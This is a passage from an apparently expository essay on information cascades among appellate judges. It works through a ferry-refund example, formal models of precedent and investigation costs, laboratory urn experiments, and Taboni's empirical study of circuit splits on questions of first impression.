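| 20% | 11 to 1 | 91.7% |
| 50% | 47 to 1 | 97.9% |
| 80% | about 430 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 100% | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

If judges with doubts voice them even occasionally, public belief keeps moving, so a long enough line of courts would still find the right answer. But a reader has to know how often doubters speak up. If only one in five does, a lawyer who assumes they all do will put the odds that the courts are right at 4,800 to 1 when they are 11 to 1.

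Some evidence suggests that opinions leave out what influenced the judge's decision. Morriss, Heise and Sisk studied federal trial judges who decided in 1988 whether the new federal sentencing guidelines were constitutional. Precedent affected which way the judges ruled but not the reasons they gave, so a reader of those opinions could not have seen how far a judge was following others. Judges with better prospects of promotion were also more likely to write an opinion, so the published reasons came disproportionately from judges with a career motive for being read. This was a single episode involving trial judges, who fully explain only a small share of their orders. Appeals judges face different pressures, but they too choose what to put in an opinion.

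Some opinions contain little of the judge's own reading. Bloomberg Law's column *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent* complains that judges treat whatever other judges have said as binding, even when those judges are only their equals and gave weak reasons or none. It doesn't measure how often this happens. When it does happen, a judge who writes "we agree with the First and Third Circuits" and cites their opinions adds no signal of her own. A judge who repeats those circuits' arguments at length may do more harm, because a later reader can easily count one argument three times.

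Readers also lose information. A busy judge may study the latest opinion closely and note only the results of the others. Suppose each judge knows all the earlier rulings but learns the private signal of only the judge immediately before her. After Abbott and Brandt order refunds, the run of refunds can still end if Castillo and Dunn both have contrary signals. Dunn learns Castillo's signal, adds her own, finds the evidence balanced and refuses the refund. If either signal supports a refund, Dunn orders one and the run can no longer end. The fifth judge then knows that the first two signals favoured a refund and that the next two were not both against it, so she orders a refund even if Dunn's signal and her own are both contrary. Every later judge has at least as much reason to order one.

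Under this arrangement the courts settle permanently on the wrong answer 9.3 percent of the time, down from 15.5 percent, so reading one opinion well removes about two fifths of the errors. If judges reduce every opinion to its outcome, such as "the Third Circuit ordered a refund", they are back where the ferry example started, however candid the opinions were.

Judicial opinions convey some kinds of information better than others. If Castillo finds a clause elsewhere in the ferry statute that defines "cancelled", she can quote it, and Dunn can look it up without having to trust her candour. The clause may settle the question. But if she only finds one reading of an ambiguous phrase somewhat more natural, Dunn can't check how strongly she felt about it. Talley's objection should therefore be strongest where earlier courts overlooked something, and weaker where judges weigh the same materials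 differently.

### How strong one judge's reading can be

A judge with a strong enough private signal can break a line of cases even if no opinion discloses anything. Smith and Sørensen's condition is whether that strength has a limit. Signals are bounded if a judge's own reading can never bring her closer to certainty than some fixed point, and unbounded if it can bring her as close as you like. Signals were unbounded in the graded example, where courts' estimates ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

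If the only change to that example is that no court's own estimate is ever below 20 or above 80 percent, public belief in a refund is 65 percent after one refund, 71.5 percent after two, 78.6 percent after six and 79.9 percent after twelve. It never reaches 80 percent, the level at which even the most sceptical possible reading would only balance the precedents.

*A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) describes the general result that when signals are bounded but vary smoothly, public belief approaches the edge of the region where a cascade would begin but never crosses it. There is therefore always some chance that the next court will refuse a refund, but after twelve refunds that chance is only about 1 in 700. Because public belief is correctly calibrated, lines of cases where it levels off at 80 percent are wrong one time in five.

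That is still better than a court ruling alone, which would be right 65 percent of the time in this example. It also just meets the standard in *Social learning equilibria* (2012), which counts a herd as having spread the available information if it is right at least as often as the strongest possible private signal would be. This standard is low, since with enough independent courts, the majority would be right almost every time.

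Rulings may still change occasionally even when judges fail to learn the right answer. *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (2015), in which people also choose whom to observe, finds that learning can fail in two ways when private beliefs are bounded. Either everyone from some point on makes the same wrong choice, or people keep switching between choices but agree for longer and longer between switches. With only thirteen circuits, a lawyer couldn't tell which of the two was happening.

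If signals are unbounded, a herd still forms, but it is almost certain to form on the right answer. In the original graded example, the odds in favour of a refund can keep growing. A calibrated belief is wrong less often as it approaches certainty, so the chance of a permanent wrong herd falls to zero.

This guarantee requires an unlimited number of courts. After n matching rulings in the graded example, the chance that they are all wrong is 1 in 2n + 2. Public belief therefore reaches 99 percent only with the forty-ninth ruling, whereas five matching independent rulings would be enough. If the first six circuits have all gone wrong, there is a 47 percent chance that the remaining seven will follow them, leaving no circuit to disagree. The speed of learning depends on how often very strong readings occur. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* gives a case in which the chance of a contrary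 choice remains significant after eight identical ones, compared with less than 1 percent in the graded example.

It is hard to say whether judges' readings are unbounded, and the answer probably varies with the question. A judge who is almost certain that six other courts are wrong can usually point to a reason, such as a definition they missed or a recent Supreme Court decision. Where the text is ambiguous and everyone has read the same materials, such certainty seems hard to justify. Unbounded signals are therefore least likely on the close questions where judges have the most reason to rely on one another.

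### Rulings that go against the grain

The models so far assume that all the judges want the same answer. According to Taboni, Talley's analysis of opinions assumes this too. Taboni's own model drops the assumption, and courts in it still learn from one another.

In one of Taboni's examples, police point a thermal camera at a house, and two courts decide in turn whether to exclude such evidence. Each court excludes it if the search was more intrusive than the court's threshold allows, and a liberal court has a lower threshold than a conservative one. Both courts know the facts but not how intrusive the search was, since the camera detects heat through walls but doesn't show what is inside. Each court receives a private signal about which ruling it would prefer if it knew how intrusive the search was. The signal depends on the court's threshold because, Taboni explains, litigants supply most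 of the information and aim their arguments at the judges whose votes they need. The second court sees the first court's ruling but not its signal.

An example, with numbers that are not Taboni's, shows what the second court can learn. Suppose that, given the facts, the search's intrusiveness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and that signals are right 70 percent of the time. Judge Ellery excludes evidence if intrusiveness is above 65. Judge Gray, who is more liberal, excludes it above 50, so she starts out thinking that exclusion and admission are equally likely to be right.

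Gray becomes 66 percent confident that she should exclude the evidence if Ellery excludes it, but only 62.5 percent confident that she should admit it if Ellery admits it. A search intrusive enough for Ellery is certainly intrusive enough for Gray, but a search that Ellery tolerates may fall between 50 and 65, where Gray would object. Taboni calls a ruling bias-incompatible if it goes against the first court's leaning relative to the second, as exclusion does here, and bias-compatible if it follows that leaning. Bias-incompatible rulings are more informative, which political scientists call the "Nixon goes to China" principle. Taboni writes that a court "learns most from a perfect ally", and a ruling from a judge who shares Gray's threshold would move her to 70 percent, more than either of Ellery's rulings would.

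The difference grows when a second conservative judge, Fox, who shares Ellery's threshold, rules before Gray does. If Ellery excluded the evidence, Fox still follows her own signal, so Gray learns from her ruling. If Fox excludes it too, Gray is 80 percent confident that exclusion is right and excludes the evidence whatever her own signal. If Ellery admitted the evidence, Fox will admit it whatever her signal, because their high threshold already favours admission. Gray then learns nothing from Fox's ruling, stays at 62.5 percent and follows her own signal. Two exclusions therefore start a cascade for Gray, but two admissions don't. If all three judges shared Gray's threshold, two matching rulings would start a cascade in either direction.

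Gray can make these inferences only because she knows the other judges' thresholds, and Taboni assumes that every court has this knowledge. If she thought Ellery was like-minded, she would give an admission too much weight. She also learns nothing from some rulings, because a court facing extreme facts rules the same way whatever its signal. In Taboni's model with p = 0.7, the first court follows its signal only when the facts lie in the middle 40 percent of the range where its preferred answer is in doubt. Outside that band, the second court decides as if it were first, and a count of rulings would again overstate the evidence.

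Differences in outlook also affect circuit splits. Taboni shows that when the first court rules in line with its leaning, a split becomes more likely as the two courts' outlooks grow further apart. When the first court rules against its leaning, greater distance has two opposing effects. The second court gives the ruling less weight, which makes a split more likely. But when a more distant court rules against its leaning, the facts are more often ones on which the second court would rule the same way anyway, which makes a split less likely. Taboni's evidence from real circuits is inconsistent with courts ignoring one another's rulings.

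Daughety and Reinganum's argument about uncorrected herds implies that more splits should give the Supreme Court more opportunities to step in. But a split between courts with different preferences may not mean that either made a mistake, since the liberal court and the conservative court may each have correctly applied its own standard. Taboni also notes that cascades can persist among people with different preferences.

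### Which obstacles hold

Truthful opinions and private signals of unbounded strength can each prevent a lasting error if enough courts consider the question. Truthful opinions work much faster, but only if judges report doubts that weaken their own opinions and later judges read those doubts. Partly candid opinions and close attention to the latest opinion only slow a cascade or make a wrong result less likely. Known differences in outlook can delay a cascade in one direction but do little to stop one in the other.

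Other features make a cascade harder to see without making it less likely. If judges vary in how sure they are, an occasional dissent can make it look as if every court is deciding for itself, even though most judges who read the statute differently follow the earlier rulings anyway. A long, well-argued opinion can look like independent confirmation even if the judge would have reached the same result whatever she thought of the statute, as the sentencing cases suggest. Readers would learn more about how much a line of ten cases is worth from a judge's statement of how she would have ruled if the question had been new than from another thorough defence of the result.

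## Does following precedent make judges investigate less?

A judge can say how she would have ruled if no other court had answered a question only if she has studied it herself. Every judge in the ferry example can do this because each receives a private signal with the case, without any effort. Real judges need time to study a question. A judge may call for more briefing and read the scholarship, or she may adopt an answer that another circuit has already given. If she adopts it, she never forms her own reading, so she has no private signal to disclose, however complete her opinion is.

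Talley's remedy of candour fails if judges follow precedent instead of investigating. If twelve of thirteen judges do this, their thirteen opinions contain only one independent analysis, and candour only lets later judges see that the other twelve did none of their own.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose Abbott has ordered a refund, and her ruling is 70 percent likely to be right. Brandt can follow it without spending any time, or she can carry out a full investigation that is certain to find the right answer. She thinks a wrong ruling is as bad as 100 wasted hours. Following Abbott carries a 30 percent chance of a wrong ruling, which is an expected loss of 30 hours. Brandt therefore investigates if it would take less than 30 hours, and otherwise follows Abbott.

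An investigation is worth less to Brandt if it might go wrong. If it finds the right answer 90 percent of the time, it raises her accuracy from 70 to 90 percent and is worth 20 hours. If it is right 80 percent of the time, it is worth 10 hours. If it is no more accurate than Abbott's, it is worth nothing, because a contrary finding would only balance Abbott's ruling, and she would be right 70 percent of the time whether or not she investigated.

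When all judges are equally accurate, Brandt won't investigate if doing so takes any effort. Castillo and every judge after her face the same precedent and the same choice, so they all follow Abbott's ruling. The courts are then right 70 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent when getting a signal took no effort.

Brandt's calculation also leaves out the judges who come after her. If she is second of thirteen and her opinion reports a conclusive investigation, she and eleven later courts each avoid an expected loss of 30 hours, or 360 hours in all. An investigation that takes between 30 and 360 hours is therefore worth doing for the courts as a group, but not for a judge who counts only her own case. Each judge therefore relies on Abbott's work without adding to it.

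Litigants reduce this problem because they pay for much of the research, and the judge receives their briefs whether or not she wants them. The main burden left is the time she needs to work out who is right. That can still be long when a statute is technical, and a precedent makes it tempting to spend less time on the question.

### A court that investigates some cases and not others

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) bases its account of judge-made law on the choice between investigating a case afresh and following precedent. It quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that reopening every past decision in every case would increase judges' labour "almost to the breaking point".

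In their model, one court that lives forever decides a series of cases. The cases lie along a line, and the court doesn't know where on the line the threshold is. In the ferry example, a case's position on the line is the length of the delay, and passengers are owed a refund if the delay exceeds the threshold. For each case, the court can investigate at a cost C, which reveals for certain which side of the threshold the case falls on. Or it can rule from precedent at no cost, but incur a loss L if the ruling is wrong.

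Suppose boats run up to 20 hours late. The court has investigated two delays and found that a refund was due for the 16-hour delay but not for the four-hour one. The threshold for a refund is equally likely to be anywhere in between. If a boat is five hours late, following the four-hour precedent is wrong only if the threshold lies between four and five hours, which has a probability of 1 in 12. If a boat is ten hours late, following either precedent has a 1 in 2 chance of being wrong.

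A court that considers only the current case investigates when the chance of error is above C/L. If an investigation takes 30 hours and an error does harm equal to 100 hours, that threshold is 30 percent, which is where Brandt stopped. The court investigates delays between 7.6 and 12.4 hours and applies precedent mechanically to the other 60 percent of the unsettled range. A court that also cares about future cases investigates more of the range, because what it learns narrows the range for later cases. But Baker and Mezzetti prove that it never investigates the whole range, however little effort investigation takes, because the chance of error very close to a precedent is almost zero and checking still takes some effort.

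Whether the court ever stops depends on whether C is more than half of L. If it is not, the court keeps learning until it has found the threshold, because there is always a middle of the gap where precedent is no better than a coin toss. If C is more than half of L, the court eventually stops, draws a line through the middle of whatever gap is left and rules by that line from then on. A court that cares only about the present case never starts. If the court gives each case δ times the weight of the one before, it stops when the gap is no wider than this fraction of the whole range:

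4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL)

With C at 60 hours, L at 100 and δ at 0.95, the court stops investigating when the gap is down to about 50 minutes of the 20-hour range. With δ at 0.8, it stops when the gap is down to four hours.

In this way, the law settles into a mixture of efficient and inefficient rules. Judges who follow the line decide correctly for most delays, but the error is permanent for delays between the line and the true threshold. The judges all want the best rule and know that theirs is probably a little off, but correcting it would take more effort than it is worth to them.

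Baker and Mezzetti's examples include the mailbox rule in contract law, under which an acceptance takes effect when it is mailed. Courts have made few exceptions, and Baker and Mezzetti suggest this is because parties can write their own terms, so errors do little harm. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, since courts might also leave the rule alone because businesses value a stable rule.

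### Same delay, different ruling

In the model, a sensible court will also sometimes treat identical cases differently. In the ferry example, a boat 13 hours late falls outside the range that the court investigates, so its passengers get a refund by analogy with the 16-hour case. The next boat is 12 hours late, and the court investigates and finds that no refund is due. The gap between the precedents now runs from 12 to 16 hours, and the court investigates only delays between 13.2 and 14.8. If another boat is 13 hours late, its passengers get no refund, by analogy with the 12-hour case. In the published article, Baker and Mezzetti (2012) add that such inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns.

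The court can change course like this because it gives no weight to its own mechanical rulings, so only investigated cases move the edges of the gap. An outside court that reads the opinions may not be able to tell which cases were investigated. Suppose that, before any of these later cases, the court refuses a refund for a seven-hour delay by analogy with the four-hour case, and a second court assumes that the ruling came from an investigation. When the second court then sees a nine-hour delay, it estimates a 22 percent chance that refusing a refund is wrong, and it follows the precedent. The real chance is 42 percent, high enough that it should have investigated. After a few such mistakes, a rule can extend far beyond the last case that anyone investigated.

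Two of the model's assumptions make it more optimistic than Brandt's example. It has a single court with one set of preferences, so there is no one to free-ride on, and that court's investigations never fail. Baker and Mezzetti argue that occasional mistakes would cancel out over the long run as long as decisions were informative on average. This seems weaker than the rest of their argument, because mistakes cancel out only if courts keep checking questions they have already studied, and precedent is meant to save them that effort.

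### When being bound makes judges work harder

In Baker and Mezzetti's model, the court can abandon a mechanical ruling as soon as it learns the ruling is wrong. Chen and Eraslan (2020), in *Learning While Setting Precedents*, study what happens when the court must keep following it. Their decision maker also faces a line of cases with an unknown threshold, but one investigation reveals the threshold exactly. If precedent is binding and she has refused a refund for a nine-hour delay, she must refuse one for every shorter delay, even if she later discovers that the first ruling was wrong.

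Binding precedent makes a judge investigate more early on, because a careless ruling will bind her in future cases. Later, it makes her investigate less, because there is little point in finding the right answer when precedent already determines how she must rule.

One of Chen and Eraslan's examples fits the ferry line. The threshold lies somewhere between 4 and 16 hours, an error is worse the further the delay is from the threshold, and an investigation is as bad for the judge as being wrong by two hours. Solving their equations shows that a judge who is free to depart from precedent investigates any delay between about 6.2 and 13.8 hours. A bound judge starts by investigating a wider range but, as precedents accumulate, ends up investigating nothing. Their earlier draft, *Information Acquisition under Persuasive Precedent versus Binding Precedent* (2016), plots the results for this example.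 The judge does better under persuasive precedent, but society, which they assume cares only about the rulings, does better under binding precedent.

The paper simplifies to two kinds of case to find out when this holds. The numbers here are not from the paper. Suppose boats are equally often six or fourteen hours late, and the statute is equally likely to require refunds for both, for the fourteen-hour boats only, or for neither. A judge who doesn't investigate should order refunds only for the fourteen-hour boats. A wrong ruling counts as a loss of 60 hours for a six-hour boat and 100 for a fourteen-hour one, and each case counts 90 percent as much as the one before. The table gives the expected total loss from wrong rulings, in hours.

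| Length of an investigation | Loss under persuasive precedent | Loss under binding precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 200 to 260 hours | 18 | 0 |
| 260 to 273 hours | 18 | 130 |
| Over 273 hours | 267 | 267 |

If an investigation takes less than 200 hours, the judge investigates the first case under any precedent system, and if it takes more than 273 hours, she never investigates. Between 200 and 260 hours, a judge who isn't bound by precedent guesses on six-hour cases and waits to investigate a fourteen-hour one, where more is at stake. A bound judge investigates at once, because she would be stuck with her guess. Between 260 and 273 hours, even a bound judge guesses if a six-hour case comes first. She is then stuck with that ruling, and what remains is no longer worth investigating, so she guesses on the fourteen-hour cases as well.

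Chen and Eraslan show more generally that, in this two-case setting, binding precedent serves society better only when investigation costs less than some threshold, which rises with the importance of the decisions. They also show that this still holds if an investigation settles only the case at hand. In the example, however, the gain from binding precedent when the cost is below the threshold is much smaller than the loss when the cost is slightly above it.

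The gain also depends on whether the judge's effort counts as a loss to society. Chen and Eraslan leave it out, arguing that her rulings affect far more people than her workload does. If an investigation takes 230 hours, binding precedent avoids 18 hours' worth of errors but requires about 21 more hours of work, with later work discounted like later errors. If society valued her hours as highly as she does, it would always prefer persuasive precedent.

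For binding precedent to make a judge investigate more, she must also care about later cases. A judge who cares only about her own ruling puts in the same effort under both systems, so binding precedent merely preserves her mistakes. American circuits mix the two systems. Abbott's ruling binds later panels in her own circuit, which gives her a reason to be careful if she cares about them, but Brandt sits in another circuit and can copy or ignore it. Chen and Eraslan also consider a series of judges who want the same law, use written opinions to pass on what they learn, and each bear the burden of their own investigations. These judges free-ride under both systems. Chen and Eraslan report that binding precedent still raises effort early and lowers it later, based on numerical work they don't reproduce.

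### How far a decided case reaches

Both models assume that one investigated case can settle many others: if no refund is due after a nine-hour delay, none is due after eight. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, drop this assumption because law is full of exceptions that nobody could predict from similar cases. A refund might be due after a ten-hour delay that strands passengers on the quay overnight, but not after a longer one that lets them go home to sleep.

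Their model gives each set of facts a score. In the ferry example, a positive score means no refund, a negative score means a refund, and a score far from zero means a clear case. As the facts change, the score follows a Brownian path, which is random but has a general trend. A higher court can hear a case and learn its score. Lower courts must estimate the scores of other cases, and Callander and Clark show that they do best to reason by analogy, drawing a straight line between the scores of the nearest precedent on each side and ignoring all other precedents.

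If those precedents are at p₁ and p₂, the variance of the estimate for a case at p is σ²(p − p₁)(p₂ − p)/(p₂ − p₁), where σ² measures how erratic the law is. Suppose the higher court has found that no refund was due at both 4 and 16 hours, and σ² is 1 per hour. For a ten-hour delay, the variance is 3. If both precedents were clear, with scores of 3, there is a 4 percent chance that the ten-hour passengers should win. If both were close calls, with scores of 1, the chance is 28 percent, although a list of outcomes would be the same in both situations. Outside the range of decided cases, the variance grows without limit as the distance from the nearest precedent increases. Delays of 10 and 22 hours are both six hours from the nearest precedent, but the variance for the 22-hour delay is 6 because it has a precedent on only one side.

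In Callander and Clark's model, a higher court chooses which cases to hear, and each one uses some of its resources. They prove that the court stops hearing new cases after a finite time. It stops suddenly, because once a further case isn't worth hearing, the court learns nothing new, so the next one isn't worth hearing either. Some of the law therefore always remains unknown, whereas in Baker and Mezzetti's model a court eventually learns the whole rule if investigating takes few enough resources.

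Callander and Clark's model has no cascades among equals, because its lower courts learn only from the higher court. But it is still relevant to Brandt's choice. If her boat differs so much from Abbott's that Abbott's answer is only 55 percent likely to carry over, a conclusive investigation is worth 45 hours to her instead of 30. Judges have the least reason to investigate again when the same question returns on nearly the same facts, as questions about a statute's meaning often do in one circuit after another.

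## Do people and real courts behave as the models predict?

If judges seldom reconsider questions that other courts have answered, long lines of matching rulings should be common and hard to break. Researchers have looked for this pattern in laboratories, where they know each person's private signal, and in the federal circuits, where they see only the rulings.

### Six people and two urns

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) introduced the experiment that most later ones copy. Participants earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenter was using. Each in turn privately drew a ball from that urn and announced a guess to everyone. The ball's colour indicated the right urn two times in three. If the first two guesses match, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the urn they name. A third person who draws the other colour should still follow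 them, because her draw only reduces the odds to 2 to 1.

When the early guesses made following rational, cascades usually formed, but they were less stable than the theory predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues re-counted the 45 six-guess sequences in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (working paper 2004, journal article 2007). A cascade formed and held to the end in 64 percent of them, and one formed and then broke in another 27 percent. People whose own draw contradicted the cascade followed the draw more than a quarter of the time. Even among people whose draw agreed with the cascade, nearly 5 percent departed from it, apparently by mistake.

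Because of these departures, a person who follows a cascade gives others some information about their own draw. Suppose that 25 percent of people whose draw contradicts a cascade depart from it, as do 5 percent of those whose draw matches it. About 88 percent of people will then join a cascade that is right, and about 82 percent will join one that is wrong. Each person who joins therefore multiplies the odds that the cascade is right by about 1.08, whereas an independent guess would double them. Nine followers supply roughly as much evidence as one independent guess, while followers in the ferry example supplied none.

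Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment with ten people in each line. Goeree and colleagues counted an unbroken cascade after the tenth guess in 62 percent of Hung and Plott's sequences. Hung and Plott also tried a version that rewarded conformity, modelled on proceedings where people gain by making their reports match others'. They report substantial cascades.

### Lines of twenty and forty

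A line of six or ten guesses is too short to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues therefore put students from Caltech and UCLA in lines of 20 and 40. Each student drew one ball from an urn on a computer screen, saw every earlier guess and then guessed, earning a dollar if right and ten cents if wrong. In some sessions the draws were right five times in nine (56 percent), and in others six times in nine (67 percent). The standard theory predicts one cascade per line, which starts early and lasts to the end.

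| Accuracy of each draw | People in line | Lines | Lines with one unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades per line | Average length of a cascade, in guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Cascades formed in all 322 lines but lasted to the end in only 25. Of the students who broke a cascade, 84 percent had a draw that contradicted it. The next student could not see that draw but usually behaved as if the break was informative, guessing in line with their own draw about three quarters of the time.

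Later cascades were right more often than earlier ones, because wrong cascades were more likely than correct ones to reverse after a break. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21 percent of the time, while the cascade that followed a broken correct one was wrong less than 6 percent of the time. Correction was still slow, because nearly four in five of the wrong cascades that broke re-formed on the same wrong answer. At that rate, a wrong cascade has to break almost five times, on average, before it reverses, and thirteen circuits would leave room for few such breaks.

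To explain this, Goeree and colleagues assume that people make mistakes, that they make a mistake less often when they expect to lose more by it, and that everyone knows this. In their model, a person who believes an answer is right with probability π chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π))), where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. If λ = 5 and Castillo has a contrary reading, she thinks the precedent is 70 percent likely to be right and departs from it 12 percent of the time. With a matching reading, she is 93 percent confident in the precedent and departs only 1.4 percent of the time. A departure therefore strongly suggests that her reading was contrary, while her agreement is weak evidence for the precedent. Because every choice adds a little information, public belief would reach the truth in an endless line of people.

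The students also gave earlier guesses too little weight relative to their own draws. Goeree and colleagues call this base rate neglect and find that it made the group learn somewhat faster. It resembles the slight overconfidence described in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, which makes the second person in a queue more useful to everyone behind her.

Their data also show how the students broke ties. When the evidence balanced exactly, they followed their own draw 85 percent of the time. If judges in the ferry example break ties the same way and their readings are 70 percent accurate, the courts settle on the right answer 81 percent of the time. That is between the 84.5 percent when undecided judges always trust their own reading and the 75 percent when they toss a coin.

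How far these results carry over to judges depends partly on how accurate the judges' readings are. Unbroken cascades appeared in 3 percent of the lines when draws were 56 percent accurate and in 13 percent when they were 67 percent accurate, but in a single extra session with 75 percent accuracy they appeared in 28 lines out of 30. The 70 percent accuracy assumed for the ferry judges falls between the last two levels. The students also learned after each round which urn was the right one, so they had many chances to notice that the crowd could be wrong. Judges rarely learn which answer was right, but they write opinions, which the students could not do.

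### 239 questions that were new to the circuits

The most detailed evidence from real courts comes from Taboni, who compiled a data set to test his model of courts with different outlooks. He searched the published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1993 to 2021 for the phrase "first impression" and found more than 6,000 cases. He kept those on search and seizure, freedom of speech and criminal law, taking a random subset of the criminal cases. For each question, he followed citations backwards and forwards to find the first ruling by every circuit that had answered it. Because he counts only these first rulings, no court in the sequence was bound by an answer from its own earlier panels. This excludes obedience to binding precedent, the most obvious behavior that could be mistaken for a cascade.

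The resulting dataset has 239 questions and 1,326 rulings, an average of between five and six circuits per question. Taboni coded each ruling as liberal (for the defendant or the speaker) or conservative, and called a question split if it drew at least one of each. The circuits split on 83 questions, or 35 percent. The share is the same among the 171 questions whose latest ruling came in 2015 or earlier, so the overall share does not seem to be low merely because recent questions have had no time to split.

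When a second circuit takes up a question, it disagrees with the first about one time in five. If the circuits have all agreed so far, the chance that the next one disagrees tends to fall with each ruling. It is below 5 percent by the seventh circuit, and Taboni observed no new splits after the ninth.

These figures do not fit the strict cascade of the ferry example, in which no later court with an ordinary reading departs once the first two courts agree. If only about 20 percent of questions split at the second court and 35 percent split in the end, many must have split for the first time at the third court or later.

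A falling rate of splits fits the weaker herding in the graded example, where readings vary in strength and a long line of rulings makes departures rare but still possible. It could also occur if courts ignored one another.

### Followers, or easy questions?

Suppose that half of all new questions are so clear that every court answers them alike. On the other half, each court is right 70 percent of the time and decides without looking at any other court. Courts mostly split on the hard questions within the first few rulings. So when the first six courts agree, the question is usually easy, and the seventh agrees too because the answer is obvious. The table compares this hypothetical with the graded herding example. Each row gives the chance that a court disagrees when all earlier courts have agreed.

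| Court now ruling | Courts that watch one another (graded readings) | Independent courts, half the questions easy |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| 3rd | 7.4% | 13.3% |
| 5th | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| 7th | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 10th | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Both columns start near 20 percent and fall below 5 percent by the seventh court, as the real circuits do. A modest number of easy questions could explain the falling rate without any influence between courts. Taboni recognises that courts can agree because the facts are extreme or because they received the same private signal, but he does not mention easy questions as a reason for the falling rate.

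No court departed after the first nine had agreed, but this is weak evidence because only 13 questions reached a tenth ruling without a split. If one in ten courts in that position would depart, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no departures among 13.

Taboni offers two better tests, both based on the order in which courts rule. If courts decided independently, the first and second courts to rule on a question should agree as often as the ninth and tenth. But in the circuits, the later a ruling comes, the more often the courts after it agree with it.

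Easy questions alone cannot produce that pattern. In the imaginary world above, any two courts agree on a question 79 percent of the time, whatever order they rule in. The pattern also doesn't seem to arise because easier questions reach more courts. Split questions reached a median of six circuits and unsplit ones a median of five, so the questions that reach many courts are, if anything, more contested.

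The other test uses questions on which all but one circuit agreed. If courts ignore one another, the lone dissent is equally likely to come from any position in the order, so with six circuits, a third of lone dissents would come from the first two. In the strict ferry model, all of them would. Taboni finds that lone dissents come disproportionately early, which again contradicts independence regardless of how hard the questions are.

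The time between rulings weakens both tests. The median gap between the first and last ruling on a question is 14 years. In that time Congress may amend a statute, or the Supreme Court may decide a related case that changes how every judge reads the law. Suppose two circuits rule before such a decision and five rule after it. The five will tend to agree with each other and disagree with the earlier two, even if none has read another's opinion. The two early rulings will then look like isolated dissents from a growing consensus.

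Changes in a court's judges could have a similar effect. Taboni states the condition that a court's leanings must not depend on when it hears the question. That is less certain when rulings are years apart on average than it would be if the circuits had all ruled within a few months.

His main statistical result does not settle the matter either. He compared every pair of courts that had ruled on the same question and measured the ideological distance between their panels. Greater distance made disagreement more likely when the earlier court had ruled in line with its leaning, and less likely when it had ruled against it. For an average liberal panel and an average conservative panel, the chance of a split differs by about ten percentage points between the two situations. If they are not separated, the opposite effects cancel and ideology seems to have no influence on splits.

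But both patterns would appear even if courts never saw each other's rulings, since a search that a conservative court finds too intrusive will usually seem too intrusive to a liberal court too. In Taboni's model, only a rise in disagreement after a ruling against the court's leaning would have proved that courts learn from one another, and he found that disagreement fell. He presents the tests based on order as evidence against independent decisions and does not claim that they confirm his model.

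### What the sample leaves out

A question enters the data only if some judge described it as one of first impression, in an opinion or its synopsis. In an earlier collection of such cases by the *Seton Hall Circuit Review*, the phrase appeared in about 80 percent of the opinions, so a search for it probably misses some questions. It may be especially likely to miss the strongest cases of herding, because a circuit that adopts another's answer in a sentence has little reason to announce that the question is new. If every circuit does this, the question never enters the sample.

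The choice of these three fields matters too, because Sunstein expected cascades mainly on technical questions. Many judges hold firm opinions on police searches and free speech, and the sample contains no tax, bankruptcy or pensions cases, where the circuits might follow one another far more closely.

Finally, the coding captures only who won. Two courts that ruled for the defendant on incompatible theories count as agreeing, so the data miss some disagreement about the law. The data also exclude questions that litigants dropped after one discouraging ruling, because a question had to reach at least two circuits to be included.

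### Influence without a cascade

Even if the tests based on order are right and circuits do influence one another, it does not follow that judges set aside their own readings.

A judge may change her mind because another circuit's opinion points to a clause she had overlooked. Her ruling then reflects a better reading than her first one, as Talley would expect, but a table of results would record it as one more court following the others.

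Through colleagues' personal connections, Taboni found and interviewed five former clerks to appeals judges. They said their judges used other circuits' opinions for guidance and then did what they thought best. Those opinions seem to have influenced the judges without dictating their rulings, but five people are a small sample, and a clerk may not know how a judge would have ruled without them.

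Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices, and gave them signals that varied continuously instead of the usual coloured balls. Someone who leans slightly towards the crowd's answer and someone whom no signal could move make the same choice, but they report different beliefs. Researchers have no comparable record for judges, who do not write down a view before they read the precedents.

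Lindquist and Cross, in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory* (2005), note that courts quite often say they would have decided differently had the question been new. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1986), for example, the Fifth Circuit explained that it would have applied a broader test for employment discrimination if precedent had allowed it. Castillo made the same kind of disclosure in her candid opinion, but the Fifth Circuit was explaining why it followed a binding precedent. A judge who follows a merely persuasive precedent against her own reading would have to admit that she did so by choice.

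Judges who have already formed a view seem reluctant to give it up. Lindquist and Cross describe a study by Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal of Supreme Court justices who had dissented from a landmark ruling and then faced later cases on the same issue. The dissenters deferred to the precedent only 11.9 percent of the time. They had heard the original argument and lost the vote, so their position was very different from that of a judge interpreting a statute for the first time. But their behaviour suggests that cascades are a danger mostly among judges who have not yet made up their minds.

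### Whose ruling came first

David Klein's 2002 book *Making Law in the United States Courts of Appeals* examined what influences circuit judges when they consider a new legal rule. His sample of rules came from antitrust, environmental, and search and seizure law, so it included the technical fields that Taboni's lacks. According to Lindquist and Cross's summary of his results, another circuit's decision on the same issue significantly predicted how a court would rule, as did the first ruling judge's prestige and expertise in the field.

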